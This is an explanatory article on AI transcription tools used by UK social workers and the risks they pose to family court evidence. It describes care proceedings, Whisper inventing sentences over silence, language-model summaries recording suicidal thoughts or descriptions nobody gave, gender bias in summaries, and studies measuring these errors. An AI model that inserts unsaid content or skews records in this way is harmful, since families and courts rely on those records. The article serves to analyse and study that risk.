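# Social workers' AI transcription tools and the reliability of family court evidence

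## What did JUSTICE warn of, and how do social work records reach court?

An AI transcription tool records a conversation, turns the speech into text and drafts a summary or form from it. Social workers use these tools on home visits and in meetings with families, and some of the output ends up in the papers that family court judges read. In September 2026 the legal charity JUSTICE warned that the practice was "impacting the integrity of written documents" and posed "significant risks" for family justice. The worry is that a tool can add words to a record that nobody said, and that the recording that would show the error may be gone before a court hears the case.

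JUSTICE, founded in 1957, is the UK section of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of senior lawyers. It has 18 staff and a cross-party membership ranging from students to senior judges, according to its *Building a fair future for all*. The warning was about proof, and it came from Ellen Lefley, JUSTICE's deputy legal director, who leads its work on artificial intelligence. Lefley is a barrister who practised family, civil and criminal law in the North East of England before joining JUSTICE, according to its profile page, *Ellen Lefley*.

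The warning appeared as a blog post on the charity's website, and Legal Futures called it a blog when reporting it on 10 September in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*. In November, the Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) described it as "research by JUSTICE". That overstates it, because Lefley's evidence about errors comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI. According to a commentary on the study by CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law, the institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland during 2025. Lefley's own contribution is the legal reasoning about how such errors would affect a court.

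JUSTICE has also published a separate, full-length report on AI, *AI in our Justice System* (Adams Bhatti, 2025). It sets out a general framework under which anyone who brings AI into the justice system should aim at a recognised goal of that system, and should pause or stop if serious risks to rights emerge. The report leaves the detail for family, criminal and civil law to later work.

### The claims

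Lefley begins by saying that transcription tools have spread rapidly through British public services in the last year or so. She says many of them use a language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting likely continuations. Where the audio is poor or has long silences, the model helps to "fill in gaps and infer content", which makes the text more plausible but also makes fabrication more likely. She argues that the tools have therefore "integrated a hallucination risk as a design choice". Hallucination is the usual term for fluent AI text that has no basis in what anyone said.

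She argues that this has already happened in social work. She cites an example from the Ada Lovelace Institute, in which a summary wrongly recorded that a person had expressed suicidal thoughts.

She then claims that the tools "delete the original audio in 30 days as standard". Legal Futures paraphrases her as saying that some tools fill gaps while others delete, but the sentence it quotes refers to "these tools" in general. Her argument is strongest where the same tool does both, because once the recording is deleted, no one can play it back to correct an invented sentence.

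Judges in care cases have to find facts, and the best evidence in a dispute about what a parent said is a recording of the parent saying it. A council might rely on a record of suicidal thoughts, and the parent might answer, "I didn't say that". Lefley writes that if the audio has been deleted, the court cannot do its job properly, and she calls this "potentially a fatal flaw" in the safeguards. She also warns that a parent who did say the words can deny them, knowing that no recording will contradict the denial, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

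She contrasts this with criminal justice, where the police and the Crown Prosecution Service have a joint operating procedure that stresses keeping the original audio when AI transcribes it. She thinks it "unrealistic" to expect vendors to change their designs unprompted. She proposes no retention period herself and asks only for a system-wide discussion, including judges, practitioners, social workers, regulators and people who have been through care processes, to settle the right standards for family cases. Those standards would have to weigh preserving audio against data protection law's limits on keeping personal data and the cost of storage.

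Lisa Harker, who directs the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, a research organisation, also saw the issue as a current one. In March 2026 she told the Family Justice Council's annual conference that court documents "frequently contain AI-generated content". In *Improving children's lives*, Harker (2026) attributed this to social workers' transcription tools, lawyers' searches for case law and the chatbots that people without lawyers use to write their submissions. She gave no count, so "frequently" is her judgment, though she is well placed to make it.

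### Care proceedings

Courts take an interest in social workers' notes because of the powers that councils hold. The main statute in England and Wales is the Children Act 1989. It requires a local authority (the council, which employs most child protection social workers) to make enquiries when it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child in its area is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. Social workers visit the home, see the child, and talk to the parents, the school and the family doctor. Most of these enquiries never lead to court. The council may offer help, or a meeting of professionals may agree a child protection plan, which sets out what has to change and who will check. If concerns remain, the council normally writes to the parents to say that it is considering court action, and this letter entitles them to free legal advice. In an emergency, the council can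 go to court at once.

In care proceedings, a local authority (the council) asks a court for an order giving it responsibility for a child. The parents respond to the case, with legal aid whatever their means. The child is also a party, usually through a children's guardian, a social work professional who is independent of the council and comes from Cafcass in England or Cafcass Cymru in Wales. The guardian instructs a solicitor for the child and tells the court what outcome would be best for the child. The court can also allow expert evidence, for example from a psychologist or from an independent social worker, who works outside the council and is instructed by the parties to assess the family. A judge or a bench of magistrates decides the case without a jury, almost always in private.

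A Cornwall case heard at the family court in Truro in September 2026 shows who takes part in care proceedings. The council had applied for care orders for three children. An earlier fact-finding judgment had established that the parents subjected two of them, and an older sibling, to extensive physical abuse. By then, the Transparency Project reports, the mother had left the country and was taking no part. The father, who faced criminal charges and probable deportation, wanted relatives abroad to bring the children up. The guardian backed the council's plans but wanted it to keep considering relatives. A psychologist and an independent social worker had both written reports.

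A court can make a care order only if it finds that the case crosses what lawyers call the threshold. The child must be suffering significant harm or be likely to suffer it, and the harm or its likelihood must stem from care that falls short of what one could reasonably expect of a parent, or from the child being beyond parental control. The council must prove the facts on which it relies, on the balance of probabilities. In *Re H* (1996), the House of Lords held that "likely" means only a real possibility, one that a court cannot sensibly ignore. But it also held that the court must base its finding of that possibility on facts the council has proved, not on suspicion. A prediction about a child's whole future may therefore rest on a handful of past events and remarks, so a dispute over a single remark can matter a good deal.

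The test is easier to meet at the start of a case. To make an interim care order, which can let the council remove a child from home during the proceedings, the court needs only reasonable grounds for believing that the threshold conditions exist. It often has little evidence beyond the council's papers, and the hearing may take place within days of the application. An error in a record could therefore contribute to a child's removal long before anyone tests it in cross-examination.

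Once the threshold is met, the court asks what the child's welfare requires, and it may make no order at all. Under a supervision order, the child usually stays with the family while the council advises and monitors. A care order gives the council parental responsibility and can last until the child turns 18. The parents keep their own parental responsibility, but the council can stop them from exercising it. The court may instead place the child with a relative, sometimes under a special guardianship order, which gives that relative the main say in the child's upbringing. The gravest outcome is a placement order, which lets the council place the child with adopters, without the parents' consent if necessary. The adoption that normally follows permanently ends the parents' legal relationship with the child.

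Scotland has a different system. A children's hearing, which is a panel of trained volunteers, makes most decisions about compulsory care, and a sheriff rules on disputed facts. The *Emerging Insights Series* from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection, has discussed what AI might mean there.

### From the home visit to the court bundle

Suppose a mother tells a social worker that she has a glass of wine once her son is asleep. The tool records and transcribes the conversation, then drafts a summary that includes the line "Mother disclosed drinking alcohol in the evenings while caring for her son." A tired reader would probably let that pass, because the boy was in the house and she was looking after him. But "disclosed" makes her remark sound like an admission, and the summary leaves out that she mentioned only one glass.

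The social worker intends to read the summary over, but may not do so before saving it to the case record, the council's official file on the family. Recording is such a large part of the job that a group set up by the Department for Education to find ways of cutting unnecessary workload gave it a separate strand of work. The results are in the department's *Artificial Intelligence AI in case recording*. Once the line is in the file, other documents draw on it.

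One is the chronology, a dated list of significant events. Whoever compiles it has a line or so for each visit and writes, "4 March. Mother discloses evening drinking while sole carer." The assessment comes next, in which a social worker weighs up the child's needs and the parents' ability to meet them. Its author may be a colleague who took over the case later and never heard the conversation. Working from the file, she writes that the mother "has disclosed regular alcohol use while in sole charge". She has added the word "regular", inferring it, not unreasonably, from the plural "evenings".

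If the council goes to court, the social worker sets out its case in a written statement and signs a declaration that she believes the contents are true. The remark about wine is now part of a professional witness's evidence, alongside reports from the police and the school. The council's lawyer condenses the allegations further in a threshold statement, which court rules limit to two pages. There, the remark might become "The mother misuses alcohol, placing the child at risk of neglect." The parents reply in writing to each allegation. If the mother concedes the point, perhaps because she does drink a little and wants to seem cooperative, the court can treat it as established without hearing any evidence about 4 March.

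The psychologist and the guardian have read the papers, and their reports may mention the drinking as well. A judge could end up with five or six consistent documents and could easily mistake them for corroboration, when they all derive from one summary of one remark. The drift in this example needs no AI after the first step, since people produce it themselves when they summarise other people's summaries. The tool changes the first step, which used to be a note written by someone who was in the room. BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers making the general point that inaccuracies in care records could affect decisions about people.

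The court bundle, the indexed set of papers that everyone uses at a hearing, tends not to show how the council's evidence was drawn from its records. Practice rules have long excluded social services files by default, apart from assessments on which a party relies, to limit how much judges have to read. The council also does not have to serve its records of key discussions with the family when it applies, but it discloses them if a party asks. The mother's lawyer can ask for the note of 4 March, and the guardian has a statutory right to inspect the council's records. Either of them would then find the summary, which already contains the mistake. To check the summary they would need the transcript, and if the transcript was wrong they would need the recording.

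If the audio is kept for only 30 days, the figure Lefley gives, anyone seeking it for court would nearly always be too late. Statutory guidance in England has long allowed social workers up to 45 working days, about nine weeks, to complete an assessment, so the audio of a first visit could be deleted before the assessment is finished. Care proceedings have a statutory target of 26 weeks, and many take longer, so a social worker may give evidence about a conversation from the previous year. The Transparency Project points out that she might struggle to recognise the tool's version of it, especially if she did not review the note near the time. The mother can give her own account from memory, but she has an obvious interest in the outcome. She may also have secretly recorded the meeting. Community Care's *Parents increasingly making covert recordings of social workers for court* reports that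 family justice leaders have warned that more parents are doing this, some from lack of trust and some with later proceedings in mind.

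## How can a transcription tool write what nobody said?

Beam, whose transcription tool many social workers use, warns in its instructions for health staff that transcripts and summaries may contain "content that was not said". The tool runs two AI models, and either can add such content. Speech recognition produces a word-for-word transcript, and a language model then drafts the summary from it. The language model never receives the audio, so it cannot check the transcript against what was said.

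### The route into the case record

Camden Council in London planned pilots of two products in spring 2025, covering adults' and children's social work. Its *Full Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025) sets out the steps for using Beam's tool, then called Magic Notes. The social worker taps a button on a work phone to start and stop recording. The audio goes to Beam's cloud storage, and nothing stays on the phone. Two AI models produce the transcript and the summary, and Beam emails a link to the social worker, who checks the draft, pastes it into the council's case management system and makes any edits it needs.

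Magic Notes is now called Beam Notes. According to Somerset Council's *About Beam Notes (Magic Notes)*, it runs in a web browser on any device and can record without an internet connection. Beam suggests that users who cannot record a meeting dictate a voice note afterwards, which the tool turns into a full summary. That recording contains only the professional's account, so playing it back would not settle what a parent said.

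The models inside the tool have changed. In Camden's pilot, the speech recogniser was Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, and another OpenAI model wrote the summaries. Camden's document also mentions a small model, "Chat GPT, v4.0-mini", but its wording links that model to Access NotesCentre, the other product in the trial. *Magic Notes*, Newcastle City Council's transparency record about its adult social care service, shows that by December 2025 Beam had moved to a recogniser from Deepgram, a speech technology company, and kept Whisper as a fallback. The record says an OpenAI language model writes the summaries but doesn't give the version. It also lists Eleven Labs, another speech company, as a Beam subcontractor but doesn't describe its role.

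The models behind the summaries are likely to change again. Beam's *Data Processing Agreement* (2026) allows the company to add a subcontractor on 30 days' notice to the council, so two summaries in the same child's file may come from different models. An accuracy figure for one model would be a poor guide to the accuracy of the other.

Less is public about the main alternatives. The government's Incubator for AI built Minute, which 22 councils piloted. The government's page *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries* says Minute combines "a transcription engine and a large language model", but doesn't name either. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government is developing a successor, Local Transcribe. The ministry's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) says housing officers will use the tool first, with other frontline services to follow in 2027,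 and describes children's social care as a priority for councils.

Microsoft Copilot is a general-purpose assistant that can also transcribe (Parker, 2025, *Transcribing trust*). In online meetings, it works from the transcript that Microsoft Teams makes. Teams uses Microsoft's Azure speech service, according to the University of Melbourne's *About Automatic Speech Recognition*. Azure offers more than one model, and customers with recorded audio can choose Whisper instead of the default, according to Microsoft's *Use cases for Speech to text*. Anyone trying to establish how a particular transcript was produced would need to know the model and the date as well as the product's name.

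### Misheard words and mixed-up speakers

A speech recogniser chooses words that fit both the sound and the surrounding words. This helps with mumbled speech, but it causes errors when the speaker uses a less likely word. *AI Voice Transcription (II)*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of a system that writes the surname Schindler as "Hitler". Specialist speech also causes errors. Gould, describing a University of Surrey study of Supreme Court hearings, reports that off-the-shelf recognisers mistranscribe "my lady", which barristers pronounce "mee-lady".

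Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, identify the same risk in police interviews. They are concerned about local dialect, and about children, people with learning difficulties and people who speak English as a second language. A children's social worker may encounter all of these in an ordinary week. Camden saw scope for its tools to translate conversations, which "may avoid the need for an interpreter". But Calder and colleagues note that language models struggle with idiom and dialect when they translate. Without an interpreter, a parent and a social worker who share no language would have little chance of noticing a mistranslation.

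Developers usually measure mistakes by word error rate. They add up the words that a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, and divide the total by the number of words spoken. Every word counts equally. If a father says "I have not hit him" and the transcript drops "not", it reverses his meaning, but in an otherwise perfect transcript of 1,000 spoken words the error rate would be 0.1%.

Newcastle's record cites Beam's figure of 98% transcription accuracy. Members of a committee consulted by Essex County Council raised concerns about a 4% inaccuracy in the same product. If both figures refer to words, an hour's conversation of about 9,000 words would contain between 180 and 360 errors. Most would be harmless, but neither percentage shows how many would change the meaning. Camden lowered its rating for the risk of inaccuracy from medium to low on the grounds that the pilot would establish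 whether the tool was accurate. This did not reduce the risk while the pilot was under way.

The tool also has to work out who is speaking, which engineers call diarisation. Software typically does this by grouping stretches of audio with similar voices. FeedbackFruits, a company that makes teaching software, warns that its transcripts may attribute speech wrongly when several people share one microphone. People share a microphone when a social worker records them with a phone on a kitchen table, perhaps with a television on and a toddler shouting. If a grandmother says "I lost my temper with him" and the tool attributes the line to the mother, the record is false even though every word is correct. The standard word error rate would not count this mistake.

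### Text generated over silence

Mishearing at least starts with a sound. Whisper can also produce whole sentences where there was no speech, because of the way it writes. It builds a transcript one piece at a time, and for each piece it calculates a probability that depends on the audio and on the text it has already produced:

P(next word | words so far, audio)

When someone speaks clearly, the audio largely determines the answer. During a silence, or under the noise of a washing machine, the audio carries almost no information about the next word. The calculation then comes close to

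P(next word | words so far)

which is what a language model computes when it continues a piece of text. The result is a plausible next line.

Whisper can also signal that it has detected no speech, but its training probably weakened that signal. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, paired with existing transcripts that did not always match the sound. A video might end in music, for example, while the caption reads "Thanks for watching". OpenAI's published code discards text when the model estimates a more than 60% chance that there is no speech. By default, however, the code keeps the text if the model gave its own words a high enough probability, so invented text can get through if it is fluent and predictable.

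For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short segments of speech through the version of Whisper available in 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained entire phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. The researchers classed 38% of these inventions as harmful, for instance because they introduced violence or made up a relationship or a health problem. Inventions were more common in transcripts of people whose speech contained more silence.

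An Associated Press investigation that October found that Whisper was producing whole paragraphs that nobody had said, some of which mentioned violence. People were using it to transcribe medical appointments at the time. One of the reporters describes the investigation in *How I Teamed Up With Academics To Investigate Transcription Software* (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

The 1% figure comes from an old version of one model, so it would be wrong to apply it to Beam Notes today. It is also a figure for short segments, and a single home visit would contain a great many of them. The finding about pauses is more likely to apply to other recognisers that generate text in this way. Frightened or upset parents often speak haltingly, and a social worker may pause on purpose to let someone think.

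Later researchers have reduced the problem. Barański and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper on audio that contained no speech and found that certain invented phrases recurred. They compiled a list of these phrases and removed them from transcripts automatically. This method works well for stock phrases but is much less effective when an invented sentence happens to suit the conversation.

In *Calm-Whisper* (2025), Wang and colleagues traced more than 75% of the model's inventions on a collection of city noises to three of the 20 components, called attention heads, in the part that writes the text. Retraining those three cut inventions on non-speech audio by over 80%, while word error rate on ordinary speech rose by less than 0.1%. A simpler remedy, already common, is to run a separate program that passes only the stretches containing speech to the recogniser. This program can still pass on speech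 from a television or cut off someone who speaks very quietly.

Newer recognisers also mishear less. Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 1 Model Card* reports a lower word error rate than Whisper and several recent rivals across 25 languages. But the test, FLEURS, consists of people reading sentences aloud, which is very different from a conversation in a kitchen. Word error rate also counts invented words together with misheard ones. So although the result is good evidence of progress on mishearing, it is only weak evidence about what the model would write during a long pause.

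### What the language model adds

The summary can be wrong even when the transcript is perfect. The language model receives the transcript with instructions on what to extract and how to arrange it. In a two-month trial in Luton's children's services, the council agreed these instructions with Beam in advance, and they varied by type of meeting, according to Luton Council's *Magic Notes privacy notice* (2025). A council might reasonably want every assessment to cover the same subjects, but a heading such as "Parental mental health" can lead the model to write something under it even if nobody discussed the subject. The instructions therefore need to allow "not discussed" as an entry.

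Hertfordshire Constabulary trialled a tool called ADA, which drafts witness statements from interviews. One draft said "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", but Calder and colleagues report that nobody had described the woman during the interview. The model may have added a description because witness statements often include one, though the published account does not establish the cause.

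More often, perhaps, the model draws an inference and records it as a fact or a need. Camden's assessment describes a demonstration in which staff acted out a conversation. The person playing the resident briefly mentioned struggling slightly to use their phone. Neither participant picked up on the remark, but the tool did, and it suggested looking into technology training. Camden called this "a clear benefit". It may have been, but the same process could turn a parent's passing comment into a concern on file, and a colleague reading the file later would not know how little the parent had said.

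The Essex committee asked about the difference between what people say and what they mean. A mother who says of her teenage son "I could murder him sometimes" is probably complaining about something minor, such as an untidy bedroom. A summary that reports "thoughts of harming her son" would then misstate her meaning, but anyone who checked the transcript would find words that seem to support it.

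Summaries can also change the tone of a conversation. Calder and colleagues warn that language models may remove swearing and flatten emotion, both of which can matter when a court wants to know how someone spoke. Beam tells users to add non-verbal cues themselves, because an audio recording cannot show that a father was crying or that a child had moved behind the sofa.

A study by Sam Rickman, which Parker describes, tested whether tone also depends on the subject's gender. It used language models to produce 30,000 summaries from the real case notes of more than 600 people, presenting the same notes as a man's and as a woman's. Meta's Llama 3 gave similar results for both, but Google's Gemma did not. In one case Gemma wrote that Mr Jones was "unable to access the community", while Mrs Jones could manage her daily activities despite problems with mobility and memory. A reader might accept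 either version, but they suggest different levels of need. Because the two models differed, a council cannot assume that its own tool has the problem or is free of it.

These tools can draft more than the summary. Nottingham City Council (2025) says it uses another Beam product, "Beam Notes: Build (Reports)", in adults' and children's social care. Beam's data agreement lists chronologies and reports among the documents its platform can generate. A false sentence could therefore pass from a visit note into a chronology and then into a report without anyone retyping it.

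### An invented example

This exchange is made up. A social worker visits Kelly, who has a two-year-old son called Jay, and asks how things have been. "Up and down," Kelly says. She looks at the floor for six seconds while the washing machine runs. Then she gets up to fill the kettle and says, over the noise of the tap, "Mum has him Fridays when I'm at the hub." She means the family hub, where the council runs a parenting group.

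In the transcript, Kelly says, "Up and down. I can't do this any more. Mum has him Fridays when I'm at the pub." The recogniser generated the second sentence over the silence and transcribed "hub" as "pub" in the third. The language model has to fill in the section headed "Parenting capacity", and it writes, "Kelly stated that she can no longer care for Jay. She leaves him with her mother every Friday to go to the pub."

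Someone who played the recording would hear a muffled word where the transcript has "pub", and might well recognise it as "hub". Where the transcript has Kelly saying she can't do this any more, they would hear only the washing machine. The transcript alone would be much less help to her lawyer. It would show that the summary went too far in taking "this" to mean looking after Jay, but it would appear to confirm that she said she couldn't go on and that she spent her Fridays in the pub.

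### Is the risk of hallucination a "design choice"?

Lefley's phrase "design choice" is a fair description of Whisper. OpenAI built a recogniser that relies heavily on predicting text, which helped make it more accurate. The company reported in 2022 that, across a varied set of recordings, Whisper made about half as many errors as models trained on a standard collection of audiobooks. The size and variety of its training data also contributed to that result. In a noisy home, a recogniser of this kind may well capture more of what a family said.

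Her explanation of the mechanism fits Whisper less well, because she attributes the gap-filling to large language models, whereas Whisper's prediction happens inside the speech recogniser itself. Some developers add a separate language model to repair the transcript afterwards, but the benefit is uncertain. Calder and colleagues cite research in which this step created new errors when the developers had not trained the model for the task. Neither Camden nor Newcastle describes such a step in Magic Notes, and both say the language model is used once the transcript is complete. Her claim is therefore too broad to explain how every tool fills gaps, although any tool that drafts a summary with a language model may invent content.

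Developers still have a choice. According to the University of Melbourne's guide, Azure's speech service can return a confidence score between 0 and 1. A developer could set a minimum score and print "inaudible" wherever the score falls below it, much as a human transcriber would. The transcript would then have more gaps, and checking it against the recording would take longer. Some errors would still get through, because a recogniser can give wrong words a high score. In Kelly's case, a cautious setting might have caught "pub" but missed the invented sentence.

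Another type of recogniser labels each fraction of a second separately and can label it as blank. Its errors tend to be misspelt fragments, which readers notice more easily than a fluent invented sentence.

Some of these decisions are now settings. Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 2 Model Card* describes a "verbatim" transcript, which keeps hesitations and false starts, and a "clean" one, which removes them. If a father says "I didn't, I mean, I only pushed him", a court may want the words he abandoned. A council that chooses the clean version because it is easier to read will not have those words in its transcript.

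Developers can restrict the drafting step too. Technology Record's *Issue 37* (2025) describes Draft One, a tool from the police equipment company Axon that writes incident reports from body-worn camera audio. Axon has set the model to follow the audio strictly, and officers must edit parts of the text before they can approve a report. The description comes from a trade magazine's feature on Microsoft's technology, so it is evidence that the design exists, but not that it works.

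MHCLG plans continuous automated checks of Local Transcribe for bias, transcript accuracy and summary quality. These checks could reveal that a model performs badly overall or worse for some groups, but they would not necessarily catch a false sentence in one family's summary.

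## How often are the records wrong, and are handwritten notes better?

Most of the examples now cited, including the one JUSTICE relies on, come from *Scribe and prejudice?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's February 2026 report on AI transcription in social work. The report shows that errors occur but not how often, because the researchers asked social workers about their experience and did not test records against recordings. The nearest measurements come from medicine, a study of older people's care records, and tests of speech recognition. Research shows that human note-takers also make mistakes, leaving out much of what they hear and sometimes writing down things that never happened.

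### What social workers reported

The interviews at the 17 local authorities ran from spring to autumn 2025 and covered adults' and children's services. Published accounts disagree on the number of interviews. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), says the institute interviewed 39 social workers, as well as senior staff who buy and evaluate the tools. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, presented the findings at a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, and said there were 39 interviews in total. He said most were with social workers, and that the team also spoke to senior managers and to specialists from industry and universities. The researchers coded the interviews by theme and drew five main findings.

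The central claim of the fourth finding, on accuracy, is that the tools create "new mechanisms for people's experiences to be misrepresented in official records" (quoted in Rowley's *Scribe and Prejudice*, a notice for the Probation Institute).

In the best-known example, reported by BASW, a social worker said the tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had never talked about it. According to Bruff, the social worker found the passage while checking the draft and removed it before anything reached the council's system, a detail that later accounts tend to omit. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a Christian policy charity, however, says that erroneous warnings of suicidal ideation "have been reported in official records". The case Bruff describes shows that a tool can invent a suicide risk, but not that such an error has stayed in anyone's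 file.

The errors that did reach files sound more trivial. One social worker told the institute that a colleague had failed to proofread a record properly, and that a child's file now contained wrong names and a passage about somebody's cat. Wrong names can still matter, because a record of a family meeting that gives an uncle's name instead of the stepfather's could mislead readers about who lives with the child.

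Another worker said the transcripts often contained "gibberish". CASCAIDr notes that mistranscription was a particular problem with accents and dialects. Bruff also described a document that focused on matters such as the weather or a pet, when the social worker wanted it to record that the parents' intense arguments were distressing their child. Such a record would misrepresent the visit even if every sentence in it were true. One social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting its wording.

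Interviewees reported seeing AI errors that had survived in colleagues' records, but none reported any in their own. Bruff explains that people felt confident they had caught their own errors, but a social worker who misses an invented sentence cannot report it. This suggests that interviews undercount errors. Interviews could also exaggerate how common errors are, because people remember an invented suicide risk more readily than 50 accurate summaries. The size of both effects is unknown.

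### What it would take to find a rate

Bruff said it was "quite difficult to say exactly how frequently these errors are occurring", because councils evaluate the tools separately and mostly measure time saved. Some councils had run thorough evaluations that involved people with experience of care. Many others wanted to but could not afford it.

Managers' impressions are often favourable. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar that Magic Notes had produced "more detailed and accurate case recordings". His council has about 300 regular users, but he did not describe any comparison of the records with the audio recordings, and a more detailed record is not necessarily more accurate.

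A proper measurement would start with a fairly large random sample of conversations. Someone who had not taken part would listen to each recording, mark every statement in the finished record as supported, distorted or invented, and list what the record had left out. If a council checked 50 records and found no serious invention, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, because at that rate a sample of 50 would contain no serious invention about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that the rate was no higher than 1%, the council would need to check about 300 records and find none.

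It would also need to count errors in the draft separately from errors in the version the social worker approved. The error rate in the approved version matters to a court, and it reflects the tool and the social worker together. The error rate in the draft reflects the tool alone and shows how much work the social worker has to do.

### Beam's reply

Beam responded to the study by distinguishing specialist tools from general ones. It said it had evaluated its own product for bias and that the product automatically checked for hallucinations.

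The distinction between specialist and general tools has some basis. Councils agree the headings and instructions for Magic Notes, whereas a social worker who opens a general assistant may just ask it to summarise a meeting. Parker (2026), one of the institute's directors, says in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article about the report, that some dedicated suppliers commit to designing a pilot and an evaluation with every council that uses their product. Unofficial use of generic tools is less likely to get that scrutiny. But Magic Notes runs on speech and language models from general suppliers, so it inherits their weaknesses, which good instructions can reduce but not remove. Neither Bruff nor BASW names the tool that invented the suicidal thoughts, so that example doesn't show whether specialist products are safer.

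Automated hallucination checks can help catch statements in the summary that the transcript does not support. Usually, a second model checks each statement against the transcript. If the summary says that a father hit his son and nothing in the transcript resembles this, the check should flag the sentence. The check is much weaker when the speech recogniser made the mistake. In the invented example of Kelly, whose "hub" became "pub", the check would pass the claim that she spends her Fridays drinking, because the transcript would support it. To catch that error, the software would have to go back to the audio, for instance by running a different recogniser and comparing the two transcripts.

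Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* describes an evaluation that Beam commissioned of its AI tool from the researchers Rob Procter and Stanislav Zhydkov. Adult social care staff said the tool saved time but also reported inaccuracies and assumptions in its output, some of which took a while to edit out. The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*, a case study of a London borough, reports early trouble with misheard names, repeated information and background noise, and says Beam added features in response.

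These accounts are useful because the people in them reported faults despite having a stake in the tool's success, but they do not include an error rate. Newcastle quotes Beam's 98% figure for transcription, which does not cover summaries. To judge the bias evaluation, a council would need to know how many people's records Beam tested, which characteristics it varied, which models it used and how large the differences were. In February 2026 Parker wrote that councils had no detailed information on how the tools compare for bias or accuracy.

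### Testing summaries for bias

One independent study does give that kind of detail, though it tested language models and not any product. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) swapped the gender in the records of 617 older people and compared the models' summaries of the two versions. Since only the gender differed, a consistent difference between the summaries had to come from how the model handled gender. Google's Gemma treated men and women differently, and Meta's Llama 3 did not.

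He compared the summaries' sentiment, wording and subjects. Two older models from 2019, BART and T5, showed smaller gender differences than Gemma, which wrote more directly about men's health problems and more often played down women's needs. eWeek's *Study* repeats an example in which a man was described as having "a complex medical history" and a woman with identical abilities as "living in a townhouse".

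The LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* calls this the first quantitative measurement of gender bias in AI-generated case notes from real care records. The study is well designed, but it is a limited guide to child protection because the records concerned older people and the models worked from notes that professionals had already written, not from transcripts of conversations. The test also shows only that the two summaries differ, not whether the man's version is too alarming or the woman's too relaxed.

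It does identify an error that other checks would miss. Both sentences about the older person could be true, so a search for invented statements would flag neither. Parker thinks a social worker would find low-level, persistent bias harder to spot than a plain inaccuracy. That seems right, because a social worker sees only one summary, not the version with the gender swapped. In care proceedings, a mother and a father may be competing to look after the same child. If a tool described one parent's difficulties more bluntly than the other's, it could make that parent look worse without saying anything false. Rickman's results don't show which parent would lose out with a newer model, or whether either would.

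### How AI and human notes compare in medicine

Doctors started using similar tools before social workers did, and researchers have counted the errors in medical notes more carefully. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians review 450 notes that a language model had drafted from consultation transcripts. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.5%) contained something the transcript did not support. The clinicians classed 84 of these as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

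The percentage sounds small because it is a rate per sentence. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so there were about four invented statements for every ten notes. The percentage is also an average across the different instructions and methods the researchers tested, some much better than others, so it is not the rate for any product on sale. The best combinations produced major errors at lower rates than earlier studies had reported for human note-takers. The study started from transcripts, so a misheard word in the transcript would have counted as correct.

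Asgari and colleagues also found that the drafts left out 1,712 relevant statements from the transcripts, 286 of which the clinicians considered major. Omissions outnumbered inventions by about nine to one, and major omissions outnumbered major inventions by more than three to one. The tool's most common fault in this test was leaving things out, as a tired human does, although people usually worry about AI tools making things up.

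A second study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm and colleagues, 2025), used audio recordings of 97 outpatient appointments in five specialties. For each appointment, an AI tool wrote one note and a doctor wrote another. Reviewers scored the notes without knowing which were which, and found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes.

The doctors' notes were also slightly more accurate, shorter and more consistent, while the AI notes were more thorough and better organised. For overall quality, the doctors' notes scored 4.25 out of 5 and the AI notes 4.20. Yet the reviewers preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the doctor's note 39%.

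That preference is a little worrying for anyone who relies on readers to notice unreliable records. Specialists who closely compared pairs of notes marked more hallucinations in the AI notes but still tended to prefer them, presumably because they were fuller and easier to follow. A judge or a children's guardian has only one version and no reason to be suspicious of it for being well organised.

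The comparison also favoured the doctors, who worked from the recording and its transcript and could go back to them as often as they liked. A social worker typing up a visit in the car has neither, so her notes would probably contain more errors. But a medical appointment is easier to summarise, because it usually has one patient, a quiet room and a predictable order of questions. A home visit may involve several relatives who disagree, and the important remark may come at the front door as the social worker is leaving. Neither 31% nor 20% is a safe estimate for social work, and the gap between them might also be larger or smaller.

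### Whom the tools mishear

An average error rate can hide large differences between families. Suppose a tool transcribes conversations with 90 families at 99% accuracy and with another ten at 89%. Its average is 98%, which is Beam's figure, but the ten families' records get 11 words wrong in every 100. If those ten families are the ones with strong accents, limited English or a speech impairment, the people least able to challenge a record would have the least accurate records.

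Researchers have found gaps of this kind, though mostly in older systems. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that the main cause was pronunciation and rhythm rather than vocabulary or grammar.

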